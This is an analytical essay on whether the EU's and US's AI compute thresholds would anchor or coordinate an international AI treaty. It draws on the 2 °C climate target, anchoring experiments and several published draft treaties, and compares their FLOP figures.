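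The most relevant experiment, a 2014 follow-up to the grid game, let players communicate by making and revising claims for 90 seconds, with both sets of claims visible to both players. Players first made sure that they left no money unclaimed, then tried to keep the shares as equal as possible. Nearness influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions did equally well on both counts. The American Economic Association, in a note on this experiment, suggests that a focal point may have helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid pressing too hard in the same place. That is possible, but the experiment supports a more modest role. If it is a guide, states would first ask whether a threshold works and treats them fairly, and would use the fact that 10^25 or 10^26 is already law only to choose between candidates they found about equally good.

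### The 2 °C target

Experiments cannot show whether a number spreads between governments over many years. The best-documented case of this is the 2 °C limit on global warming. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) argues that the limit worked as a focal point in Schelling's sense.

The 2 °C limit on warming goes back to papers from 1975 and 1977, in which the economist William Nordhaus remarked that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He offered the figure as a first approximation and called his own way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". By 2010 he had forgotten suggesting it. A 1990 report by the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed 2 °C as an upper limit but also warned that warming beyond 1 °C might set off rapid and unpredictable damage, so policymakers could have taken either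 figure from it.

In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change calculated a limit of 2 °C on total warming. It took the highest average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages, 16.1 °C, and added half a degree of tolerance to reach 16.6 °C. The average in 1995 was 15.3 °C, which left room for 1.3 °C of further warming. Adding the 0.7 °C that had already occurred gave 2 °C. The half degree was a judgement, and a different one would have produced a less convenient number.

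The EU's environment ministers adopted the 2 °C limit in 1996, but other governments took much longer to accept it. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) recounts that American diplomats reportedly removed references to 2 °C from a draft statement that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had proposed for the 2008 G8 summit. A year later the G8 accepted the number, as did a wider forum that included China, India, Russia and Brazil. The Copenhagen Accord of December 2009 repeated it without legal force, and the Cancun Agreements of 2010 made it a formal goal. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept it and added efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C, which small island states and other vulnerable countries had pressed for.

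No analysis had singled out 2 °C as the correct limit. Jaeger and Jaeger find that studies of catastrophic risk support a range of limits, while Nordhaus's later cost-benefit comparison favoured about 3.5 °C. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, treats this as a reason to distrust the target. Jaeger and Jaeger give it much less weight. They compare the limit to a 50 km/h speed limit in towns, where drivers need one sensible round number more than they need the best one. They concede that 3 °C might have served as well.

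Like 10^25, the 2°C climate target was a round number that the EU adopted early, before there was a global agreement to put it in and without showing that a nearby number would be worse. The climate case also shows that the United States can come to accept a number it first resisted. But it is a single success, and nobody has counted the European figures that other governments ignored. The target also had Angela Merkel's persistent support. She was the German environment minister when the EU adopted it, and she proposed it again to the G8 as chancellor. The EU may defend 10^25 less persistently, because the Commission can change the figure itself.

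A larger difference is that a temperature limit describes a joint result without specifying who must do what, so governments could endorse 2 °C in 2009 without accepting any particular cut in emissions. A compute threshold would apply to identifiable companies from the first day, and each government could work out which of its own developers it covered. States negotiating one therefore could not postpone the dispute over the game's payoffs, as the states that accepted 2 °C did. Another difference is that the climate target had scientific standing. The G8 and the Copenhagen Accord both referred to a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C, although scientists tended to regard the number as a political choice. No comparable body of experts has endorsed 10^25.

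A compute figure could also become outdated if it spread as slowly as the 2 °C climate target, because models trained with that much compute might no longer be considered advanced. Thirteen years passed between the EU's decision on that target and the G8's, but 2 °C meant the same thing throughout. If training compute kept growing at its 2010 to 2024 pace, the largest runs would grow at least a thousandfold in five years.

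Governments negotiating climate targets also faced two rival numbers, and they adopted both. Jaeger and Jaeger wrote in 2010 that 2°C was a much better focal point than 1.5°C, and by the usual tests of roundness and precedent they were right. Five years later, the Paris Agreement included both in one sentence, with a firmer commitment to 2°C and a weaker one to 1.5°C. An AI treaty could do the same, requiring simple notification at 10^25 FLOP and audits or licensing at 10^26. States A and B would not have to choose one number, but they would still have to agree on how heavy the duties at each level should be.

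## Whether the first figure on the table pulls the outcome

A focal point depends on what each party thinks the others expect. A number can also affect a negotiation more simply, by changing one party's own idea of what is reasonable. In what psychologists call anchoring, a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates, offers or settlements toward it. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments, many with students and some with judges, auditors and other professionals.

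In the classic experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then what the percentage was. People who saw 10 estimated about 25 per cent, and people who saw 65 estimated about 45 per cent. Nobody was trying to match anyone else's answer, so shared expectations cannot explain the difference.

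### How an anchor differs from a focal point

Suppose a state opens talks by proposing a reporting threshold of 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the American figure, and no delegation, including the one that proposed it, expects any other to accept it. On Schelling's theory, the proposal cannot be a focal point, so it should not change the final threshold. But if anchoring affects the talks, a delegation that would have asked for 10^25 may now ask for 5 × 10^25, and the final threshold will be higher.

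*Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (Orr and Guthrie, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers asked insurance professionals the most an insurer should pay a student with three broken ribs and a broken arm. Some read that the policy covered up to $150,000 and others that it covered up to $500,000. None of them recommended paying the full amount, yet the average maximum was $51,111 in the first group and $79,352 in the second. The medians were closer, at $50,000 and $60,000, and another experiment with insurers found no significant effect.

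An extreme opening can also make the next offer look generous. In another experiment, students received a final settlement offer of $12,000 in a dispute over a defective car. They were more likely to accept it if the other side had opened at $2,000 than at $10,000. A state that opened at 10^29 and came down to 10^26 might benefit in the same way.

The reverse is also possible. Two delegations whose preferred thresholds no foreign law could change might still settle on 10^25 as a focal point.

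### Measuring the pull

Researchers can express the strength of anchoring as an index. They show a low number to one group and a high number to another, and compare the gap between the answers with the gap between the numbers:

anchoring index = (outcome after high anchor − outcome after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers were as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

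Compute thresholds differ by factors of ten, so it makes more sense to calculate the index from the exponents. Suppose that groups shown 10^25 settle on average at 10^25.2, and groups shown 10^26 settle at 10^25.7. These numbers are invented. The index is then:

(25.7 − 25.2) ÷ (26 − 25) = 0.5

In ordinary numbers, the groups settle at about 1.6 × 10^25 and 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute lies between these thresholds, so the model would be regulated only under the first. On a linear scale, the same results give an index of only 0.38, so an index means little unless the researchers say which scale they used.

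Orr and Guthrie report average answers from several real experiments, and we can use these to calculate the index on both scales. The logarithmic values are approximate because they use the logarithms of averages instead of the averages of logarithms.

| Who decided what | Numbers shown | Average answers | Index, ordinary scale | Index, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants: African share of UN members | 10% and 65% | 25% and 45% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
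| Auditors: cases of management fraud per 1,000 companies | 10 and 200 | 16.5 and 43.1 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Mock jurors: damages for a leg injury | $100,000 and $700,000 | $90,333 and $421,538 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Business students: agreed price of a used truck | $15,000 and $20,000 | $18,110 and $19,733 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| German judges: prison sentence | 2 and 34 months | About 19 and 30 months | 0.34 | 0.16 |
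| Insurance professionals: maximum settlement | $150,000 and $500,000 | $51,111 and $79,352 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Mock jurors: compensation, with a legal cap on punitive damages | $100,000 and $50 million | $1.4 million and $7.6 million | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Five of the seven logarithmic values lie between 0.27 and 0.37. If an index of 0.3 held for a treaty, delegations that had seen only 10^26 would settle on a threshold about twice as high as the one chosen by delegations that had seen only 10^25. At the growth rate of 2010 to 2024, the largest training runs double in five or six months. The true effect is probably smaller, because Orr and Guthrie chose these experiments to illustrate anchoring. Some of the numbers also carried real information. The truck buyers, for example, learned what another customer would supposedly pay.

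The experiment with capped damages most resembles a compute threshold, because its anchor was a figure in law. The researchers told mock jurors that the law limited punitive damages, the part of an award meant to punish the defendant, to $100,000, $5 million or $50 million. The limit did not apply to compensation, yet the jurors awarded far more compensation when the limit was high. Jurors who wanted to get round a low limit would have awarded more compensation when the limit was low. By analogy, a figure that lawmakers wrote as a trigger for reporting, such as 10^26 FLOP, might influence what negotiators regard as a sensible ceiling.

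A figure first proposed as a reporting threshold would probably have less influence on a threshold set for a different purpose than on another reporting threshold. In a German study, people first considered whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The number affected their estimates of the gate's height much more than their estimates of its width.

### First offers

A figure in another jurisdiction's law differs from an offer made in a negotiation, and researchers have studied offers more closely. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which a buyer and a seller negotiated. The side that made the first offer got the better deal, and that offer strongly predicted the final price.

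Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis pooled 19 results from 16 articles and found a correlation of 0.497 between the initial anchor, usually an opening offer, and the final outcome. This suggests that openings accounted for about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. Orr and Guthrie explain the correlation as about fifty cents on the final price for every extra dollar in the opening offer, but a correlation alone can't give that figure, which also depends on how widely offers and prices vary. If final prices varied half as much as opening offers, an extra dollar at the start would go with about 25 cents at the end.

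Newer evidence is less favourable to going first. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with more than 16,000 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer did better by an average of 0.42 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a standard deviation being a measure of how much results usually vary. However, journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and statistical corrections for this produced estimates between −0.13 and 0.32, most of them indistinguishable from zero.

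The size of the opening offer seems to matter more than who makes it. Ambitious first offers led to deals 1.14 standard deviations better than moderate ones did. Two of the corrections for bias reduced this to 0.56 and 0.32, and the 0.56 estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero, but other methods detected no bias. A state might therefore gain little from being the first to propose 10^26 if the other side already expected that figure. It would have more to gain by proposing something well beyond what the other side had in mind.

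Such a proposal could also end the talks. Ambitious offers made failure more likely, with an effect of 0.42, and left the other side less satisfied. The finding on failure comes from only seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations, but it held after the corrections. The average gains from ambitious offers include only negotiations that ended in a deal, so they overstate what a negotiator gains by making one.

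Petrowsky and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,052 Americans played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. When the opening price was higher, buyers made higher counteroffers, even though three of the four openings were above their limit, and thought the talks were more likely to break down. The seller then refused every bid below the opening price and asked for more, so the buyers' final bids partly reflect that pressure. Their first counteroffers came before it and are better evidence of anchoring. The opening price accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in those counteroffers.

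A high opening offer also made the seller seem more powerful, which partly explained the higher bids. This effect should matter less between governments, which already know a good deal about each other's strength.

These results apply to a state that proposes 10^25 at the table. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a figure in a law that every delegation read beforehand, because Petrowsky and colleagues left out anchors from outside the negotiation. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten (2026), covers 2,601 results on anchoring in judgements of all kinds. The judgements of people shown high and low numbers differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, and the difference stayed large after corrections for publication bias. But the effect was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number.

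Legislatures or governments chose 10^25 and 10^26 rather than drawing them at random, so a negotiator can reasonably treat each figure as a clue to what a sensible threshold would be. But a delegation that assumed 10^25 was based on careful technical work would be giving it too much weight.

### What weakens the effect

Professional experience offers limited protection against the influence of a first figure. Northcraft and Neale (1987) varied a house's list price and found that this changed estate agents' estimates of its market value about as much as students'. Galinsky argues in *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* (HBS Working Knowledge) that a high price drew the agents' attention to spacious rooms or a new roof, and away from a small yard or an old furnace.

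Orr and Guthrie report a weaker correlation for experienced negotiators (0.37) than for novices (0.51), but the 0.37 is doubtful because their table lists only two expert samples, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.39, and no average of those can be 0.37. Their evidence that information weakens the effect is better. The correlation was 0.54 when negotiators knew little besides the anchor and 0.38 when they also knew something about the other side's position, although the margins of error overlap. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, those who felt they knew more about the subject were also less affected by the anchor.

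Focusing on one's own goals may help more than experience. Galinsky and Mussweiler found that the advantage of the first offer disappeared when the person receiving it focused on the other side's alternatives, the worst price the other side would accept, or their own target. But Orr and Guthrie list correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 for these groups, in samples of only 16 to 20. Correlations of that size could be due to chance in such small samples, but this doesn't prove that the effect had disappeared.

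Neither knowing about anchoring nor trying harder seems to prevent it. Orr and Guthrie recommend thinking of reasons why the anchor might be wrong, which gives some protection. Schley and Weingarten found weaker anchoring in studies that paid for accuracy, but the experiment with 1,968 people found that paying made little or no difference. Governments cannot solve the problem by picking resistant negotiators either. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no dependable way to measure a person's susceptibility.

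Even absurd numbers often influence people's estimates. In *What have I just done?*, Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015) asked people how many maths problems they had just solved or how many stairs they had just climbed. Extreme and nonsensical anchors still influenced the answers. In the experiment with 1,968 people, more extreme anchors had larger effects, while anchors that seemed less informative had smaller ones. A proposal of 10^29 FLOP might therefore still raise the counteroffers. If it failed, it would more likely be because it angered the other delegations and they stopped negotiating than because they ignored the number.

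### From individuals to delegations

A treaty delegation should be harder to anchor than the people in these experiments. Its government's instructions give it a target of its own, and it has technical advisers and months to find fault with a number. Its members also have to justify any concession to ministers at home, and having seen a figure before is a poor justification.

None of the experiments described here involved diplomats or compute thresholds. The nearest evidence on public officials comes from courts. In one American study, some trial judges learned that an injured plaintiff had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference, a figure judges are supposed to disregard. They awarded $2.21 million on average (median $1 million), while judges who did not know the figure awarded $808,000 (median $700,000). Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*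 summarises a meta-analysis of three decades of experiments, which also found anchoring in legal decisions. Experience in public office therefore does not by itself prevent anchoring. But the findings may not apply equally to diplomats, who have government instructions and teams of advisers, unlike a judge reading a case summary.

Anchoring is probably more likely in a negotiation over compute, because few people have any independent sense of what 10^25 FLOP means, whereas most have some idea of what a house or a broken arm is worth. Advisers can translate the figure into chips, money and existing models, which would stop a delegation from accepting an absurd one. But they cannot say at what amount of compute a model becomes dangerous, because researchers do not know. Within the range that advisers consider workable, negotiators would have little besides existing laws to guide them.

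Anchoring could also happen before the delegation leaves home. The officials who draft its instructions would look first to other countries' laws for a target. A team told to get as close as possible to 10^26 might then resist every number the other side proposed and still be anchored to a figure from those laws. Researchers assign participants their targets in laboratory studies, so those studies cannot detect this effect, which may be the most likely form of anchoring in negotiations over compute thresholds.

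The EU's own negotiations are the only real case to compare, and they give evidence both for and against anchoring. The Council's draft probably took 10^26 from Biden's order, which looks like anchoring, although copying an ally's number can also be a deliberate way to align two sets of rules. But the negotiators soon replaced it with a figure that covered GPT-4, once they had a definite purpose for the threshold. This matches the experiments in which attention to a target weakened the effect of the first offer. Still, it is one case, and nobody can know what the EU would have chosen if it had never seen 10^26.

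The effect of an opening figure also depends on how many issues are under negotiation. In the studies that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, the combined advantage of going first and asking for more was 1.17 standard deviations in talks about one issue and 0.71 in talks about three or more. A treaty would cover several issues, so 0.71 is the more relevant estimate.

A state that knows little about its rivals' plans takes an extra risk by naming a number first. *When your anchor sinks your boat* describes experiments in which one side had complete background information and the other had none, and concludes that each side did better when the other made the first offer. A government that wanted a low threshold might, for example, propose 10^26 to a rival that would have accepted 10^25.

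In the experiments above, each person usually saw a single anchor, but treaty negotiators would know both legal figures. If each figure pulls the outcome toward itself, the effects may largely cancel. Together, though, the two figures could make the range between them seem normal, so that a proposal of 10^23 or 10^28 would need a justification that 3 × 10^25 would not. This is an inference that experiments with a single anchor cannot confirm.

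### An experiment that would settle the matter

A researcher could test this with simulated treaty talks. Two teams of three, each with a technical adviser, would negotiate a compute threshold along with two or three other issues. They would read identical briefings except for one paragraph, which would mention no figure, 10^25 only, 10^26 only, or both. The threshold would be a trigger in half the sessions and a ceiling in the rest. Before the talks, each person would privately write down the threshold they thought suitable. The researcher would record the opening offers, the final threshold and whether the talks failed.

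To separate anchoring from a focal-point effect, the researcher would vary who sees the figure. In some sessions, both teams would receive it and know that the other had it. In others, only one team would receive it. That team would be told, truthfully, that the other did not have it, and could not mention it in the talks. A figure that only one team knows cannot coordinate the two teams' expectations, so if it still moved the outcome, the cause would be anchoring. If the figure mattered only when both teams knew about it, the focal-point explanation would be stronger.

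The test would also have to cover the instructions that governments give their negotiators. Some teams would receive a target from the researcher, and others would read the briefing and write their own instructions before negotiating. If the figure influenced only the second group, that would mean anchoring happens when governments write instructions rather than during the negotiation.

Such a study would need many sessions, because each one produces only one threshold. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a standard approximation for the number of sessions in each group is 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)². My guess is that final thresholds would have a standard deviation of half a power of ten. An anchoring index of 0.25 would mean a difference of a quarter of a power of ten between groups starting from 10^25 and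 10^26. Detecting it would take 16 × (0.5 ÷ 0.25)², or 64 sessions per group. With six people in each session, the two groups would need 768 people in total, and more if some sessions ended without agreement.

No researcher could recruit that many diplomats, and officials who work on AI already know both figures. A more practical plan would use graduate students for the full simulation and ask a few hundred officials from other fields for individual estimates after a briefing. If the first figure moved the officials' estimates about as much as the students' private ones, the students' talks would be a reasonable guide to what delegations would do. The researcher would have to ask all participants afterwards which thresholds they had heard of before the study, since anyone who already knew the EU's figure would not belong in the group that saw no number.

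## What figures the published draft treaties have used

Several groups have written draft treaties on advanced AI and had to choose a threshold. Some did so before 10^25 and 10^26 entered law and others afterwards, so the drafts are the closest available evidence of how people choose a treaty figure when legal ones already exist. They are weaker evidence of how governments would choose, because most of the authors are researchers or campaigners who want strict limits, and none of them had to get another country to agree to a figure.

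### The drafts of 2023

In August 2023, two months before Biden's order, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body to certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI met a common standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the 2023 proposal's threshold for regulation as 10^24 FLOP. Two of the 2023 proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, so campaigners are not the only people who have proposed low figures.

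Tolga Bilge had drafted a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation by October 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. They report no reason for either limit. The second is about a quarter above GPT-4's estimated training compute, so Bilge may have wanted to rule out anything much larger than the best model at the time.

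*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) also set two thresholds. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21, developers would have to show that they had safeguards such as information security and outside audits. The treaty text appeared in November 2023, after Biden's order. But *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a companion paper for the British AI Safety Summit, had mentioned the treaty as already drafted, so Miotti and Wasil probably chose their numbers before they could have seen the order's 10^26.

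The companion paper gives reasons for the ceiling. Miotti and Wasil describe 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". They cite a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4's high marks in exams for lawyers and students, and predictions by leaders of AI companies that human-level AI was only a few years away. They add that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. These reasons suggest that danger might be near, but they don't support any particular figure. Miotti and Wasil also warn that a threshold set "too low" would let someone build human-level AI too early, when they must mean too high.

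The 10^21 FLOP threshold is very low, and no reason is given for it. At the illustrative two dollars per chip-hour used earlier, a training run that size costs about 1,100 dollars. The small model in the European Commission's guidelines, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 75 times that much compute to train. Universities and small firms would have needed to prove their safeguards to a regulator.

Miotti and Wasil urged the British government to adopt a national cap of 10^24 FLOP and build a transatlantic alliance to support it, but Britain adopted no cap. The US order issued the same month required only reporting, and only at 10^26 FLOP.

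### The drafts since the AI Act

Later proposals repeatedly use 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, used it in a 2024 proposal under which tests for dangerous abilities would decide whether a developer could continue. According to Scholefield and colleagues, PauseAI combined it with a limit on the number of parameters and with whether the developer expected the model's abilities to exceed GPT-4's. The power of ten nearest to GPT-4's training compute is 10^25, so PauseAI could have chosen the figure without looking at European law.

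Miotti and Bilge, who had each written a draft in 2023, wrote a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, with Dave Kasten and James Newport in 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI agreement, tabulates the thresholds in eight proposals. According to its table, the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* requires licences above 10^25 FLOP and prohibits training above 10^27. The table gives the same two figures for *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for closing the "gates" to autonomous general-purpose AI that is smarter than humans.

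*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is stricter. It describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above an agreed threshold by controlling chips, computing clusters and supply chains. Koopmanschap and Barten give that threshold as 10^25 FLOP. This would turn the European figure into a ceiling, which would have prohibited the training of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

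The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI is a research group that regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as an extinction risk.

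| Date | Draft | Duties above (FLOP) | Prohibition above (FLOP) | Legal figures public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | – | None |
| By October 2023 | Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 10^23 (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10^25 | None |
| November 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^26, but probably not when they wrote it |
| 2024 | PauseAI | 10^25 | – | Both |
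| 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | Both |
| March 2025 (first version 2023) | Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | Both |
| June 2025 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | – | 10^25 | Both |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Both |

The two reviews list different figures for Miotti, 10^21 in one and 10^25 in the other, because they describe different drafts. The drafts also differ in how they count operations. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a literal reading of the treaty would exclude much of the training it is meant to cover. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

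Some proposals give no figure. The other four in Koopmanschap and Barten's table concentrate on verification and leave the threshold open. A 2024 proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues review, reserves models above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory and prohibits those whose risk is "unacceptable", but doesn't define either level in terms of compute.

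### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI's separate post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, explains the choice of 10^24 FLOP at length and cites neither the European nor the American figure. MIRI begins by admitting that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't answer the question, because someone would still have to work out which abilities go with a given prediction error. The laws also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls 10^24 a gamble that this much compute, with the methods available when the agreement starts, is not enough for superintelligence.

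MIRI argues for a low limit because the amount of training compute at which AI becomes dangerous is unknown. It compares the situation to driving in fog, where a driver who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead ought to brake. MIRI judged that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, so it set the limit well below the compute used to train them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model somewhat behind the leaders, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit.

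Improving algorithms are another reason for a lower figure. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and it expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. By then, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The upper end is close to the European threshold, so the gap between 10^24 and 10^25 is partly an allowance for delay.

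The figures also can't be too low, because a very low ceiling would give up useful AI for no gain in safety. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP has to be high enough that hobbyists don't cross it by accident. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which cost around half a million dollars in 2025. Scher and colleagues also had to account for existing models. Between 50 and 100 had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of these. The draft lets existing models stay in use but limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

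This is a much better argument than the one in *Taking control*, and a reasonable case for a ceiling below 10^25 if the purpose is to prevent superintelligence. But it gives no reason to choose 10^24 over 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24, and the comparison with a driver in fog would, on its own, support any lower number just as well. MIRI says it is not tied to these thresholds. It probably chose 10^24 because it is a round number, as most people did when Schelling's puzzle asked them to name a sum of money.

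Scher and colleagues drew their precedents from arms control rather than AI law. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 set limits below what the parties already had, so navies scrapped dozens of large ships and the two nuclear powers phased out more than four thousand warheads. These cases show that states have accepted numerical limits, even below their existing levels, but they don't indicate what the limit for AI should be.

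A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the EU uses 10^25 and California 10^26, a comparison the post had not made. The reader predicted that officials would find 10^24 outside the range of acceptable policy, and suggested that legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI agreed, replying that the team had "focused largely on the safety analysis part". Legal figures might therefore matter even to people who ignore them when writing a proposal, because they then have to explain why it looks extreme beside the law.

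An undated version of the same draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same compute figures but different governance. A council of 15 states would take most decisions by majority vote, whereas in the November draft the United States and China form the initial council and each has a veto. No state was bargaining over the figures, so the drafters could keep them while changing the governance.

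### What a low figure does to monitoring

One reason to choose a higher threshold is that it is easier to monitor. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but it gave this little weight. Its draft would instead require states to place any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP at full theoretical speed, and about four years at the speed in the European Commission's worked example.

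That works only if inspectors know where the larger groups of chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how the chance of finding a hidden facility changes with its size. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

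The next table shows how long hidden facilities of these sizes would take to reach three possible ceilings, assuming the chip speed in the Commission's example.

| H100 chips | Visible to satellites? | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone conceals it | 2.4 days | 24 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings | 24 days | 8 months | 6.5 years |
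| 100 | No | 8 months | 6.5 years | 65 years |

To exceed a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a violator would need either a building that satellites can probably spot or a long time, but a ceiling of 10^24 could be exceeded in under a month in an ordinary-looking building. This gives the two legal figures an advantage in a treaty, independent of precedent. The advantage is limited, because Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that a state trying to hide a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips might succeed.

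Another reader of the MIRI post extended this argument to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 27 hours. If that were enough for superintelligence, the reader argued, no government could enforce a ban at that level, so a plan should start from what states can enforce. A negotiator who agreed would choose the lowest threshold that inspectors could police, which would probably be nearer to 10^25 than to 10^22 FLOP.

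### Whether the legal figures influenced the drafts

Scholefield and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act, Biden's order and California's SB 1047 set a precedent for treaty proposals, but that the proposals generally use lower thresholds. The precedent is mainly the use of training compute to decide which models to regulate. They list four proposed thresholds, at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. The lower figures are not good evidence against anchoring, because the three lowest almost certainly predate both laws, and their drafters could not have been anchored by figures they had not seen.

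None of the three drafts from 2023 uses 10^25, while four of the five from 2024 and 2025 do. If date and choice of figure were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. But Aguirre's essay first came out in 2023 under another title, and that version may already have used 10^25. Counting it as a 2023 draft raises the probability to 24 per cent.

The count also treats the drafts as independent, which they are not. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre give the same two figures, so one probably borrowed from the other or both drew on a common source. Writers in this small field read each other's work closely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites both the 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil and the MIRI draft. A figure could spread among these writers even if no law used it.

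In 2023, Miotti proposed that regulation start at 10^21 FLOP, and Bilge set his lower threshold at 10^23. A year later, writing together with two co-authors, they set the starting point at 10^25. They probably took this figure from the EU, which had adopted it in the meantime. Growth in the largest training runs cannot explain the change, because it was only four- to fivefold a year and Miotti's figure rose ten-thousandfold. Better algorithms would have been a reason to lower the threshold.

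But the drafters also raised the ceiling to 10^27, from 10^24 in one earlier draft and 2.5 × 10^25 in the other. No law contains 10^27, so something else must have made them more permissive in general. They may have wanted a plan that governments could accept. If so, adopting an existing threshold for the lighter duties would be a deliberate choice, which is closer to Schelling's theory than to anchoring. Anchoring also usually moves people only part of the way toward a figure, and these drafts use the European figure exactly.

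A third possible explanation is that people started from GPT-4 and rounded to a power of ten, which would often give them the same figure even if they hadn't influenced each other. EU negotiators seem to have chosen 10^25 because it covered GPT-4, PauseAI refers to GPT-4 by name, and Bilge's upper limit was just above GPT-4 before the EU had a figure.

None of the eight drafts uses the American figure of 10^26 as a trigger or a ceiling, although it was in the first of the two laws and had the backing of the country with the leading developers. A trigger at 10^26 would have missed every model known when *A Narrow Path* came out, which would not appeal to people who thought those models already needed oversight. A ceiling at 10^26 would not have had that drawback, but two of the drafts use 10^27 instead. This counts against the idea that treaty figures will end up close to any prominent number.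 Whether a number suited the draft's purpose seems to have mattered more than how close it was to the figures in law.

Aguirre's upper limit on processing speed may also come from Biden's order. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limit as 10^20 operations per second, the same speed at which the order required companies to report a computing cluster. But the match could be a coincidence. A cluster at that speed needs 116 days to perform 10^27 operations, a plausible length for a very large training run, so Aguirre could have derived one limit from the other.

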